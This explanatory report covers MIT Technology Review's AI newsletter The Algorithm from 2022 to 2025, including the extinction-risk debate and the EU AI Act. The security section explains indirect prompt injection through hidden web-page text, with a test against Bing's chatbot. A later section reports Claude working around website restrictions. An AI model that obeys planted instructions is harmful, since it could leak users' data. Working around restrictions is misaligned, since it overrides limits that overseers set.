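# MIT Technology Review's AI newsletter The Algorithm, 2022 to 2025

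## The newsletter, its writers and Karen Hao's earlier run

The Algorithm is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence from MIT Technology Review, a magazine founded in 1899 and owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a typical edition, a reporter who covers AI explains one development in the field in their own voice. The magazine also publishes editions on its website, usually with a note that the piece first appeared in the newsletter. The note helps readers distinguish these Monday columns from the same reporters' ordinary articles and long investigations for the magazine, which can take months.

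Karen Hao wrote the newsletter from 2018. Melissa Heikkilä relaunched it in September 2022 as "The Algorithm 2.0", and James O'Donnell had taken over by early 2025. The relaunch came about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost all of Hao's run came before the public made much use of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. For a while, her successors wrote almost entirely about generative AI.

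Some people worry more about AI's present harms and others about existential risk, and the newsletter's writers had to decide how much room to give each. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use do, such as biased decisions, non-consensual sexual images or false information. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A person can take both seriously, but they compete for research money, lawmakers' time and space in a weekly email, so a reporter takes part in the debate by choosing what to cover.

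### From a Friday email to a Monday one

Hao earned a degree in mechanical engineering at MIT, then worked at the first start-up to spin out of Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, and as a reporter and data scientist at the news site Quartz. At the magazine she covered the ethics and social impact of AI and its uses for social good, according to her staff biography, MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao*. In 2018 she drew a flowchart to help people decide whether something counts as AI, which was later exhibited at a Vienna museum.

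The newsletter's title may be slightly older than Hao's time on it. An entry in the newsletter directory InboxReads, *The Algorithm* (2018), is dated January 11 of that year and names no writer. The newsletter gained some recognition under Hao. In *MIT Tech Review's Hao is leaving*, Roush (2022) wrote that the Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet, had named it one of the best newsletters of 2019. This slightly overstates the recognition, since the Webby Awards' *The Algorithm* (2019) lists it as a nominee, not a winner.

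By December 2020, The Algorithm was a paid newsletter. MIT Technology Review's sign-up page that month, *Newsletters*, listed it as a Friday email with the motto "Artificial intelligence, demystified" and the label "Subscriber Exclusive". The magazine charged $50 a year for the cheapest subscription that included it, and promised readers "No nonsense, no jargon." At least by then, Hao was therefore writing for people interested enough in technology to pay for a magazine about it.

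Hao's last day at the magazine was March 30, 2022. She went on to cover Chinese technology and society for the *Wall Street Journal*. It is unclear whether she was still writing the newsletter when she left. Roush described her newsletter work in the present tense when announcing her departure. But Reboot's *Peeling Back the PR*, an interview from when she was still the magazine's senior AI editor, describes that work in the past tense. It also mentions that she held a science journalism fellowship at MIT, which might explain why she stopped earlier, if she did. Either way, the newsletter had a gap of at least five months before its relaunch.

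Heikkilä joined the magazine in May 2022. She had previously covered AI policy for Politico in London and Brussels, according to *Melissa Heikkilä*, a speaker's biography from the technology conference Slush. In Brussels, the European Union was working out the AI Act, its law regulating AI systems according to the risk they pose, so she already knew the legislation that would occupy much of her newsletter. Earlier, she had been an assistant news editor at *The Economist* and had worked for the Finnish daily *Helsingin Sanomat*.

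Her version of The Algorithm went out on Mondays and was one of five specialist newsletters that the magazine launched late that year. The others covered China, climate and energy, health, and technology policy. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, MIT Technology Review (2023) claimed "almost 400,000 subscribed readers" for the five together. It gave no figure for The Algorithm alone, and the total may well count people twice if they signed up for two of the newsletters. With that many subscribers, sign-up was probably open to anybody, but the magazine did not say whether the relaunched newsletter was free.

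The same entry describes all five as "conversational and chatty" and casts the writer as a smart friend who keeps the reader up to date. The magazine also wanted its newsletter writers to break news. This brief was broader than demystifying AI for subscribers. It let Heikkilä report something new or give her opinion on the week's disputes, and she did both. She was openly sceptical about existential risk, for example.

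She left for the *Financial Times*, where she was to start as AI correspondent on January 27, 2025, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent*. That is the latest plausible date for the handover to O'Donnell, though the change may have been gradual. O'Donnell had been a reporting fellow at Frontline, the investigative documentary programme on American public television, and had published in *The Washington Post*, ProPublica and elsewhere. According to his MIT Technology Review staff biography, *James O'Donnell*, he is interested in what happens when AI leaves the laboratory, in self-driving vehicles, robotic surgery and chatbots. In the newsletter, he often wrote about AI in war, government and private life.

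Readers seem to have stayed. MIT Technology Review (2025) reported that recipients opened 44% of O'Donnell's emails on average, compared with 38% for the magazine's daily newsletter, The Download, which goes to nearly 250,000 people. Open rates are imprecise because some email programs load images automatically, which counts as an opening even if nobody reads the message. The comparison is probably more reliable than either number, since this problem affects both newsletters.

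Heikkilä's old and new employers, MIT Technology Review and the Financial Times, later launched a joint weekly newsletter, "The State of AI". Reporters from both publications wrote on subjects such as the race between the United States and China. The newsletter also went out on Mondays, according to Talking Biz News' *FT and MIT Tech Review partner on AI newsletter*.

### What Hao thought was wrong with AI

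Hao's best-known work from these years was her magazine reporting on OpenAI, Google and Facebook, not the newsletter. In that reporting, she repeatedly covered the difference between what companies say about responsible AI and what their business interests allow.

The OpenAI profile came first, in February 2020, when few people outside the field had heard of the company. OpenAI's stated mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical system that could match people across most intellectual work, would benefit everyone. Hao visited its offices and talked to people in and around the company. She reported that competition and the need for money had made it less open than it had promised to be at its founding. This was also her most direct encounter with claims about future danger, since the possibility of powerful AI going wrong was a large part of why OpenAI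 existed. Her profile examined whether the people who invoked that danger were keeping their own promises, a question a reporter can answer, and did not try to settle whether the danger was real.

In December of the same year Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a research paper. Google described her exit as a resignation, but Gebru said she had been fired. Hao obtained a draft of the paper and published an account of it. It was about large language models, the systems now used in chatbots, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of writing. Gebru and her co-authors warned about the energy these models consume, the prejudice they absorb from the web, and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. Hao's reporting thus covered a good part of the case critics would later make against generative AI, two years before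 ChatGPT, and the problems it described were ones researchers could already observe.

Hao's March 2021 investigation of Facebook gave her fullest explanation of why she thought this kept happening. She set out her reasoning shortly afterwards in an interview with Walt Hickey for his podcast episode *Karen Hao on Facebook's AI crisis*.

She told him that Facebook took up AI in late 2013 and early 2014 because it needed help processing the flood of posts, images and videos, and because it found that AI was very good at learning what users liked and giving them more of it. The company had wanted to maximise engagement, meaning likes, shares, comments and return visits, well before it had AI, and the technology made it much better at doing so. Teams worked to these numbers. One former engineering manager had described his team getting an alert every few days because comments or likes were down,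 and then having to find out why and fix it.

In 2018, a couple of weeks after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on millions of users, Facebook set up a team called Responsible AI. It concentrated on algorithmic bias, in which systems that learn from historical data repeat the inequalities in it. Bias was a real problem, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had accused Facebook of showing homes for sale more often to white users and homes for rent more often to minority users. Hao objected to what the team left alone, above all the way Facebook's recommendation systems spread misinformation and extreme material. Work on bias did the company little harm, helped it with a lawsuit and gave it an answer to Republicans who accused it of suppressing conservatives. Reducing misinformation would have meant recommending less of what people engaged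 with, which would have slowed growth.

She gave an example of the two aims conflicting. The Responsible AI team built tools that let engineers check whether a model affected some groups of users more than others, based on traits Facebook had estimated for each user, such as political leaning. But Facebook's separate policy team was already blocking models that detected misinformation, arguing that they were unfair because they affected conservatives more than liberals.

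Suppose conservatives and liberals each publish 1,000 posts about vaccines, and 100 of the conservative posts are false, against 50 of the liberal ones. A perfect filter removes 100 posts from one side and 50 from the other. According to documents that the Responsible AI team sent Hao, the team considered this sort of result fair, because the filter holds every post to the same standard. The policy team wanted equal effects on both groups, which would require Facebook to leave up 50 false conservative posts, take down 50 accurate liberal ones, or do some of each. The policy team's test is flawed because a more accurate filter is more certain to fail it whenever one side posts more falsehoods than the other.

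A former Facebook researcher told Hao that this had happened to a model for detecting anti-vaccine misinformation. Before the pandemic, managers told the researcher to change the model in a way that made it, in Hao's retelling, "completely meaningless". The researcher believed a working version could quickly have helped counter false claims about Covid vaccines.

Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, attacked the investigation on Twitter as soon as it appeared. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team together, publicly supported it. Hao had stronger evidence for the policy team's interference, for which she had a witness and a specific case, than for the motive behind the narrow focus on bias. Her evidence for the motive was mostly timing: about a week after President Trump tweeted a hashtag accusing technology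 companies of bias, Mark Zuckerberg called in the head of Responsible AI to ask about bias in content moderation. Hao told Hickey that she was not sure the two had discussed Trump's accusation at all, and said she thought the motive was to protect growth. Another possible explanation is that the new team started with bias because academic researchers had already learned to measure it, though that does not explain the vaccine model.

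Hao blamed the executives who set the company's targets and declined to change them, not the engineers or machine learning as such. She doubted that good intentions lower in the company could make up for those decisions. "AI fairness in service of business growth can be perverted," she told Hickey. She had also given up on Facebook reforming itself. In the three years since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, it had promised fixes but, in her view, made matters worse, so pressure to change the incentives would "have to come from the outside".

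The harms in that conversation had all happened already or were still happening: discriminatory housing adverts, vaccine misinformation in a pandemic, and the attack on the US Capitol that January. When Hickey brought up the genocide in Myanmar, Hao added that Facebook was filtering its efforts against misinformation through American interests, although most of its users lived elsewhere. Human extinction never came up. That omission is not very significant in an interview about a social network, but it fits the OpenAI profile, where Hao focused on the company's conduct even though the future danger was part of the subject.

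Her concern for people far from Silicon Valley grew into a series on what she called AI colonialism, which the magazine ran from April 19, 2022, about three weeks after she had left. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (Hao, 2022) opened the series among the architectural remains of empire in southern Spain. The pieces were again magazine features, funded by the MIT fellowship and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, restates the argument. It compares the company to the colonial powers of the nineteenth century and follows its supply chain to low-paid workers in Kenya who sorted disturbing text for ChatGPT's training. The book won prizes, but it overstated a Chilean data centre's water use by a factor of 1,000, an error that outside readers caught and Hao corrected in December 2025.

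## Generative AI and the dispute over extinction risk

Heikkilä's first edition, *AI-generated art raises tricky questions about ethics, copyright, and security* (September 2022), was about Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The start-up Stability AI had released it a month earlier for anyone to download free. Her main example was Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist who paints dragons, castles and battles in a classical style. On one site that collects requests to the program, his name appeared about 93,000 times, many times more often than Picasso's. Nobody had asked his permission, and when he searched for his own work online, he found his name attached to pictures he had not made.

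Stable Diffusion could imitate him because it was trained on billions of captioned images that LAION, a non-profit group, had gathered from the web. The remedies available in 2022 mostly required artists to act themselves. Stability AI's chief technology officer, Tom Mason, told objecting artists to contact LAION. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst had set up a website, Have I Been Trained, where people could search the collection's 5.8 billion images for their own. Some online art communities, such as Newgrounds, banned AI images, but the bans did not stop AI companies from training on artists' work.

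An opt-out only helps people who know about it, and it comes too late for models already trained on the picture. Lawsuits have had more effect. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, though the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Heikkilä was right that copyright would become a serious problem for these companies. Rutkowski's complaint is harder to take to court because copyright does not protect a style.

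She worried about security because Stability AI had released the program for free. The licence forbade illegal uses, but the company had little means of enforcing it on other people's computers.

### Avatars, polluted text and hijacked chatbots

Three months later, in the December 13 edition (MIT Technology Review, 2022), Heikkilä described trying Lensa, a popular app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into stylised portraits. The app had portrayed her colleagues as astronauts, warriors and figures on album covers. Of her own 100 portraits, 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in very skimpy clothes and sexual poses. Heikkilä is of Asian descent, and many of the portraits looked nothing like her, showing instead generic Asian women who seemed to come from anime or video games.

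Heikkilä's single batch of portraits is weak evidence about an app with millions of users. She also told Lensa that she was male, and got pictures in which she was clothed, looked assertive and could recognise herself. That comparison is more useful than the count, because both batches showed the same person. Heikkilä guessed that the app was sending the model different instructions for men. If so, Prisma Labs, the company behind Lensa, had some control over the result and could not put all the blame on the many images of naked women on the web.

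Ryan Steed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who had studied bias in image generators, told her much the same: people choose the data and decide whether to correct for what is in it. Prisma Labs replied that people of all genders got "sporadic sexualization", an answer Heikkilä rejected. She also had evidence beyond her own portraits, from a tool that Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, had built for exploring Stable Diffusion's biases. Users could see the model draw white men as doctors and architects, and women as maids and hairdressers.

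Heikkilä offered no remedy beyond the hope that people would give these problems "due time and consideration". She was much more exact about who was responsible than about what they should do. She correctly predicted that, in the short term, such models would give people easy access to fake nude images of women and children. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and some children in photographs, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

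In the same edition, Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington warned that, over time, biased pictures would spread across the internet and developers would train new models on them. A week later, Heikkilä applied this argument to writing in *How AI-generated text is poisoning the internet*. ChatGPT was about three weeks old, and more than a million people had used it, according to her companion article, MIT Technology Review's *How to spot AI-generated text* (2022).

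The argument is that language models' errors end up in the training data of later models, a process Heikkilä called "a snowball of bullshit". Companies train the models on text from the web, including its errors and abuse. The models repeat some of the errors in fluent prose, and people post the results. When the companies collect text from the web again, the next model learns from the previous model's mistakes as well as from people's.

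Daphne Ippolito, a researcher at Google, suggested two ways of dealing with it. Developers could train models on selected, good-quality text instead of the whole internet. Readers could learn to spot machine-written prose, which in late 2022 had few typos, little slang and many common words such as "the" and "is". Her research had found that people get better at this with practice. Heikkilä thought the existing detection tools were hopeless against ChatGPT. OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023 but withdrew it that July because it was not accurate enough.

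The flood of AI text did arrive, but it has mostly not damaged later models. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 35% of new websites are AI-generated or AI-assisted. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate if each generation learns only from the output of the one before, first losing rare material and eventually producing nonsense. But other researchers found that this need not happen when developers keep the human text and add the machine text to it, which is closer to what companies do. Language models have improved enormously since 2022, some with the help of text that other models generated specifically for training. Ippolito's advice to select the data was sound, and the loop Heikkilä described is what happens to a developer who ignores it.

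Her strongest warning about chatbots concerned security. *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*, her MIT Technology Review article of April 3, 2023, explained how criminals could use language models for phishing and scams without knowing how to program. She drew on it for the next day's edition of The Algorithm, *We are hurtling toward a glitchy, spammy, scammy, AI-powered internet*.

One attack was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, for example in white text on a white background. A chatbot that reads the page to answer its user may follow them, because it cannot reliably distinguish a page's contents from an instruction. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, tried a harmless version by adding invisible text to his online biography that asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot to mention cows. A chatbot later included a remark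 about cows in a biography it wrote of him. An attacker could use the same method to instruct an assistant that reads email to forward the user's messages to them.

Heikkilä reported that there was "no known fix" for prompt injection. This was the best supported of her early warnings, because anyone could repeat the trick, and it has held up. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to go away completely, and compared it to scams aimed at people. By then companies were selling assistants that could click, buy and send things for their users, so a successful attack could do far more than alter a biography.

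### The price of calling out harms

In the April 2023 edition, Heikkilä also gave an early statement of her view on existential risk. The week before, Elon Musk and many AI researchers had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training for six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Heikkilä sided with critics who said worrying about existential risk distracted people from harm AI was already doing, such as wrongful arrests and decisions that kept people poor. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had done most to make modern AI possible, also signed it.

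Heikkilä (2023) made the case at greater length that autumn in *People shouldn’t pay such a high price for calling out AI harms*, which went to subscribers on October 30 and online the next day. The White House had just issued an executive order on AI, the G7 countries had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, and the British government was about to host its AI Safety Summit.

Heikkilä took these events as a sign that a story about existential risk, pushed by Silicon Valley, was coming to dominate public discussion. She said this was bad because attention to hypothetical future harms comes at the expense of attention to real ones. She cited Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist and activist, who writes in her then-forthcoming memoir, *Unmasking AI*, that AI systems already doing harm are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real".

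The rest of the argument is about who gets heard. Buolamwini's research on facial recognition had pushed IBM, Google and Microsoft to change their systems and back away from selling them to the police, but she had suffered for it. Amazon publicly attacked her work. She checked herself into an emergency room with severe exhaustion while writing her doctoral thesis at MIT, running the Algorithmic Justice League, which she had founded, and attending congressional hearings. Heikkilä had written about burnout among such researchers a year earlier, and she said that people who point out harms also face online abuse and resistance from their employers. Meanwhile, those who warned about extinction had won over politicians such as the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Heikkilä concluded that everybody loses if governments listen to one group while the other is worn down.

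Heikkilä quotes only Buolamwini in making this argument, once from the book and once from an interview. This fits Heikkilä's sympathies at the time. In November 2022, she had pointed readers of MIT Technology Review's *How to survive as an AI ethicist* to a profile of Alex Hanna, who had left Google's ethical AI team for the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded.

The October email does mention a worried researcher further down, in the week's recommended reading. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told Heikkilä's colleague Will Douglas Heaven that he now wanted to work out how to stop a superintelligent AI from going rogue. Heikkilä's summary is fair but amused. She describes Sutskever's certainty as that of "a true believer" and introduces his remarks about machine consciousness with "It gets wilder". The magazine covered such researchers more fully in ordinary articles,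 above all in Heaven's interview with Hinton in May 2023, after Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the danger.

Buolamwini's account of the present harms is convincing. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she describes the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after facial recognition software misidentified her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had contractions in the holding cell. The audits by Buolamwini and her co-authors got results, but they were not enough to protect Woodruff. Buolamwini says that every US company they audited has since stepped back from selling the technology to police, "in varying capacities", and that more than half a dozen cities have restricted police use of it.

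Heikkilä's argument about existential risk is much weaker. She offers no evidence that concern about extinction had taken anything away from people like Woodruff. The executive order she mentions also dealt with discrimination, so it is an odd example of one concern crowding out the other. "Silicon Valley" is also too broad a term. Hinton and Bengio were academics by background, and some of the most scornful critics of extinction warnings worked in the industry, including Yann LeCun at Meta.

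Buolamwini's sentence has a different problem, which is that most people who worry about extinction don't think AI has to be sentient to be dangerous. They worry about a very capable system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and resists correction because correction would interfere with that goal. A certain harm is also not necessarily worse than a possible one. In a world of eight billion people, a one in a hundred chance of extinction would amount to 80 million deaths on average. A sceptic can fairly answer that nobody knows how to arrive at the one in a hundred, but then the dispute is about how likely the danger is, and calling it "hypothetical" does not settle that.

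### Whether one worry crowds out the other

AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan had already replied to this sort of argument in *Time* in 2023. They took the risk of extinction seriously and argued that nobody had to choose between the two kinds of harm, because work on each can support work on the other.

Buolamwini tested companies' products from outside and published the failures, and people who fear a loss of control also want outsiders to test new models. Both groups would gain from rules that make companies disclose what their systems do and pay for the damage those systems cause. Both are also trying to get machines to do what people intend, even when training data or targets lead the machines to do something else. A hiring program that learns to reject women is a small and well-understood example of that failure.

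But the overlap is only partial. Safety tests for the most powerful models would not have helped Woodruff, because the software in her case was far less advanced, and a ban on police use of facial recognition would not address the risks of superintelligence.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who were shown headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms. People in every group cared more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is fairly strong evidence against Heikkilä's claim as it applies to the public. It is weaker evidence about how ministers and grant committees respond, because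 they have to divide up a fixed amount of time or money.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who takes extinction risk very seriously, wrote in 2024 about the dispute between the two camps, usually called AI ethics and AI safety. From the safety side, calling existential risk a distraction is an incomplete argument, because a serious risk would justify the distraction. Someone who makes this argument has to show why the risk is small, and Heikkilä did not do so in October 2023. The safety side makes a similar mistake when it treats biased software as a minor matter that can wait, without asking how the delay harms the people the software affects.

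The events of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether worry about extinction crowds out attention to present harms. Governments acted against the use of Grok to undress people in pictures during the same months they were worrying about far more powerful systems. Yet the main proposals from the heads of AI companies that year had little to do with present harms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Only the risk assessments and the testing might be much use to someone doing work like Buolamwini's.

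### Whose interests the warnings serve

Many critics shared the suspicion behind Heikkilä's remark that Silicon Valley was pushing the story. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may please investors. Strict rules are easier for a rich company to follow than for a new competitor. Executives would probably also prefer that senators ask them about superintelligence rather than about artists who haven't been paid for their work.

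The suspicion looked more plausible in 2023, when companies gave up very little by issuing the warnings. By 2026 some of the people issuing them were asking for limits on their own work. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Musk backed the call. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

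It is hard to explain all this as marketing, because employees whose pay depends on their company's growth have little to gain from slowing it, and a halt in training costs money. Self-interest may still play a part, however. Amodei opposes a general pause, and a compulsory wait would suit a company that is already ahead. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. The critics of 2023 would have recognised the charge, though most of them wanted more regulation and the Trump administration wanted less. A warning can be true even if it helps the company that gives it, so motives are a poor guide to the size of the danger.

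Heikkilä's point about the consequences of speaking up has since turned out to apply to the other camp too, as safety researchers, and not only those who study bias, have complained about an employer's treatment. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The three accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, and said they feared the affair had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

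### How likely the danger is

Most of the dispute comes down to how likely people think extinction is. A person can reasonably consider the subject a waste of legislators' time if they put the chance at one in a million, but not if they put it at one in ten.

In the same autumn as the October edition, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The answers varied widely and changed with the wording of the question, and expertise in building AI does not make anyone good at forecasting its effect on the world. Still, the survey shows that the worry was common among ordinary researchers, most of whom had no company to promote.

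Since then, some of the intermediate steps have stopped being hypothetical. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the effects minimal. A month later, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia.

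This evidence doesn't establish a reliable probability of extinction, and a model that gets round a website restriction is far from being able to kill everybody. But sceptics in 2023 could say that such evidence was missing, and it makes the danger look more likely than Heikkilä allowed when she contrasted it with "the very real harms AI is causing today".

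## The EU AI Act and companies' promises to regulate themselves

Heikkilä said in a March 2024 edition, *The AI Act is done. Here's what will (and won't) change*, that she had been the first to report on an early draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, when she worked for Politico. By the time the law passed, she had also spent some months watching American AI companies try the alternative, making safety promises that carried no legal penalty.

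The AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, such as reading employees' emotions at work or building facial recognition databases from photographs on the web. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, told the Washington think tank CSIS in *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that "we should simply not have them at all". High-risk uses include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps the police. Its makers must manage the risks, use good data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Makers of chatbots and deepfake tools mostly have to let people know they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no duties for most other software, such as spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, because people can use them for almost anything.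 Their developers must document how they built the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test the model for dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The largest fines are 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added such rules later, and after ChatGPT they became one of the most disputed parts of the law. The scholarly article *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* raises the concern that a few rich companies build these models, so their political biases could spread very widely. It cites Heikkilä's reporting on this.

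### Heikkilä on the finished law

Negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, after nearly 40 hours of final talks. Heikkilä welcomed it in *Five things you need to know about the EU’s new AI Act*, sent to subscribers on December 11, calling it "a major deal" for an industry that was "currently a Wild West". "Wild West" was an exaggeration, since European privacy law already applied to AI companies, and Italy's data protection authority had used it that spring to block ChatGPT for about a month. But privacy law did not require anyone to check that a hiring program worked before selling it.

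She mentioned without comment that recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social networks, would get "a free pass". Hao had blamed Facebook's for spreading misinformation. The Parliament had wanted to classify the largest networks' systems as high-risk but gave this up in the negotiations. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because another European law, the Digital Services Act, already makes the largest platforms assess and reduce such risks.

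The March 2024 edition was more practical. Heikkilä told readers which uses of AI would disappear under the AI Act, that companies would have to label AI-generated content, and that people could complain if they thought an AI system had harmed them. She pointed out large exceptions for the police and reported that the digital rights group Access Now considered the law a failure for human rights.

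Heikkilä's *A conversation with Dragoș Tudorache, the politician behind the AI Act* (April 2024) was much gentler. Heikkilä and Tudorache talked over cava in a chateau outside Brussels, after he had hosted a conference. He said he had no regrets. He thought the law's binding duties would make companies take responsible AI seriously, and that businesses would benefit from knowing what they could and could not do. He admitted there would be "a lot of building the plane while flying".

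Heikkilä quoted no critics in the interview. She gave the objections of civil society and industry one sentence and added that politics is the art of compromise. She also invited readers to a conference the following week where she and Tudorache were both due to appear. A politician talking about his own law needed harder questions than she printed, although the conference doesn't prove that she went easy on him.

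In 2015 Tudorache read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far outthink people, and it persuaded him that governments had to regulate AI. Heikkilä had argued six months earlier that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, but Tudorache started with superintelligence and ended up negotiating a law largely about things like hiring software and police cameras.

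Heikkilä was weakest on lobbying. In December she mentioned "months of lobbying and political arm-wrestling", and in April lobbying by technology companies and "flip-flopping by some of Europe's largest economies". She did not explain in those emails what anyone had asked for. The economies were France, Germany and Italy, which proposed in November 2023 to replace the binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both promising AI companies, wanted lighter rules. *Time* had reported in June 2023 that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the law while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. Heikkilä had followed all this for years, and these details would have helped her subscribers judge how far to trust companies that asked for rules.

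### The delay

Her forecasts about the contents of the law were mostly accurate, but her dates were too early.

| What Heikkilä expected in March and April 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The law enters into force in May 2024 | It did so on August 1, 2024 |
| The bans start by the end of 2024 | They started on February 2, 2025 |
| Developers of general-purpose models disclose more about how they build them | The duty began on August 2, 2025, and the power to fine them a year later |
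| The whole law applies within two years | High-risk duties start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts |

Most of the high-risk duties, the core of the law, were originally due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and an amendment in 2026 set the new dates. The main official reason was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. Several governments had also missed the deadline for choosing the authorities that would enforce the law. The Week's *The EU's landmark AI Act 'rushed' out as countdown begins on compliance* had reported early on that the Act did not specify who might enforce it in each country. Companies had wanted more time too, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus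 and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

Heikkilä had warned in March 2024 that the hard work was only starting and that regulators still had to get set up. The delay applied to the rules for high-risk uses. These largely cover the areas she had emphasised in December 2023, when she introduced the law as a way of reducing harm in health care, education, border surveillance and public services. The rules for general-purpose models, which deal partly with the more distant dangers she was sceptical about, started on time.

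The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, warned that the AI Act could become a "paper tiger" because its rules are unclear and the authorities lack the capacity to enforce them. The think tank also found "glaring loopholes" in the requirements for the models that take the most computing power to train.

### Objections from industry and from rights groups

Fortune (2023) reported that the December 2023 deal disappointed both lobbyists and activists. Companies objected mainly to the cost. According to The Week, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology industry group DigitalEurope, complained that Europeans would be hiring lawyers while everyone else hired programmers. Andreas Cleve, who runs the Danish healthcare start-up Corti, thought the expense could make it very hard for entrepreneurs in advanced technology to succeed in Europe. On this view, the law helps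 the giants that lawmakers wanted to restrain, because a company with 20 employees can't afford a compliance department as Google can.

Estimates of the cost depend on who makes them. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation put it at €31 billion over five years for the European economy. The centre is part of a Washington foundation that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple help fund. It based its estimate on a study by CEPS, a Brussels research institute, but CEPS researchers replied that the figure was far too high, partly because most AI systems would not count as high-risk. The argument about small companies is stronger. A firm with no system for documenting and checking its products must build one before it sells its first high-risk program, and that costs much the same whether it has ten customers or ten thousand.

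When the Parliament approved the law, Meyer (2024) asked in Fortune's technology newsletter whether it would put Europe at a disadvantage. Europe already had few leading AI companies before any part of the Act applied, so the law can't be the main reason it is behind, though it could make catching up harder.

Rights groups thought the law had too many loopholes. Soon after the deal, Access Now warned that without a definitive legal text, there was still plenty of room for error in the definitions and exceptions. The final law includes several exceptions that such groups had opposed. Police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for suspects in serious crimes, if a court or independent authority approves. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not borders, where officials might use it on asylum seekers. The Act does not cover systems that governments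 use only for national security. A company may also decide for itself that its product poses no significant risk, even if the product's use is on the high-risk list.

Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff after running facial recognition on recorded video. Her case shows why these groups care about the details of the EU's ban, which covers only live recognition. A search like the one in Detroit would be legal in the EU as a high-risk use, and the safeguards for such uses now start in December 2027.

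### Promises to the White House

The United States had no such law. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included doing safety research, rewarding outsiders who found flaws, and having testers attack their models before release (red-teaming). President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete".

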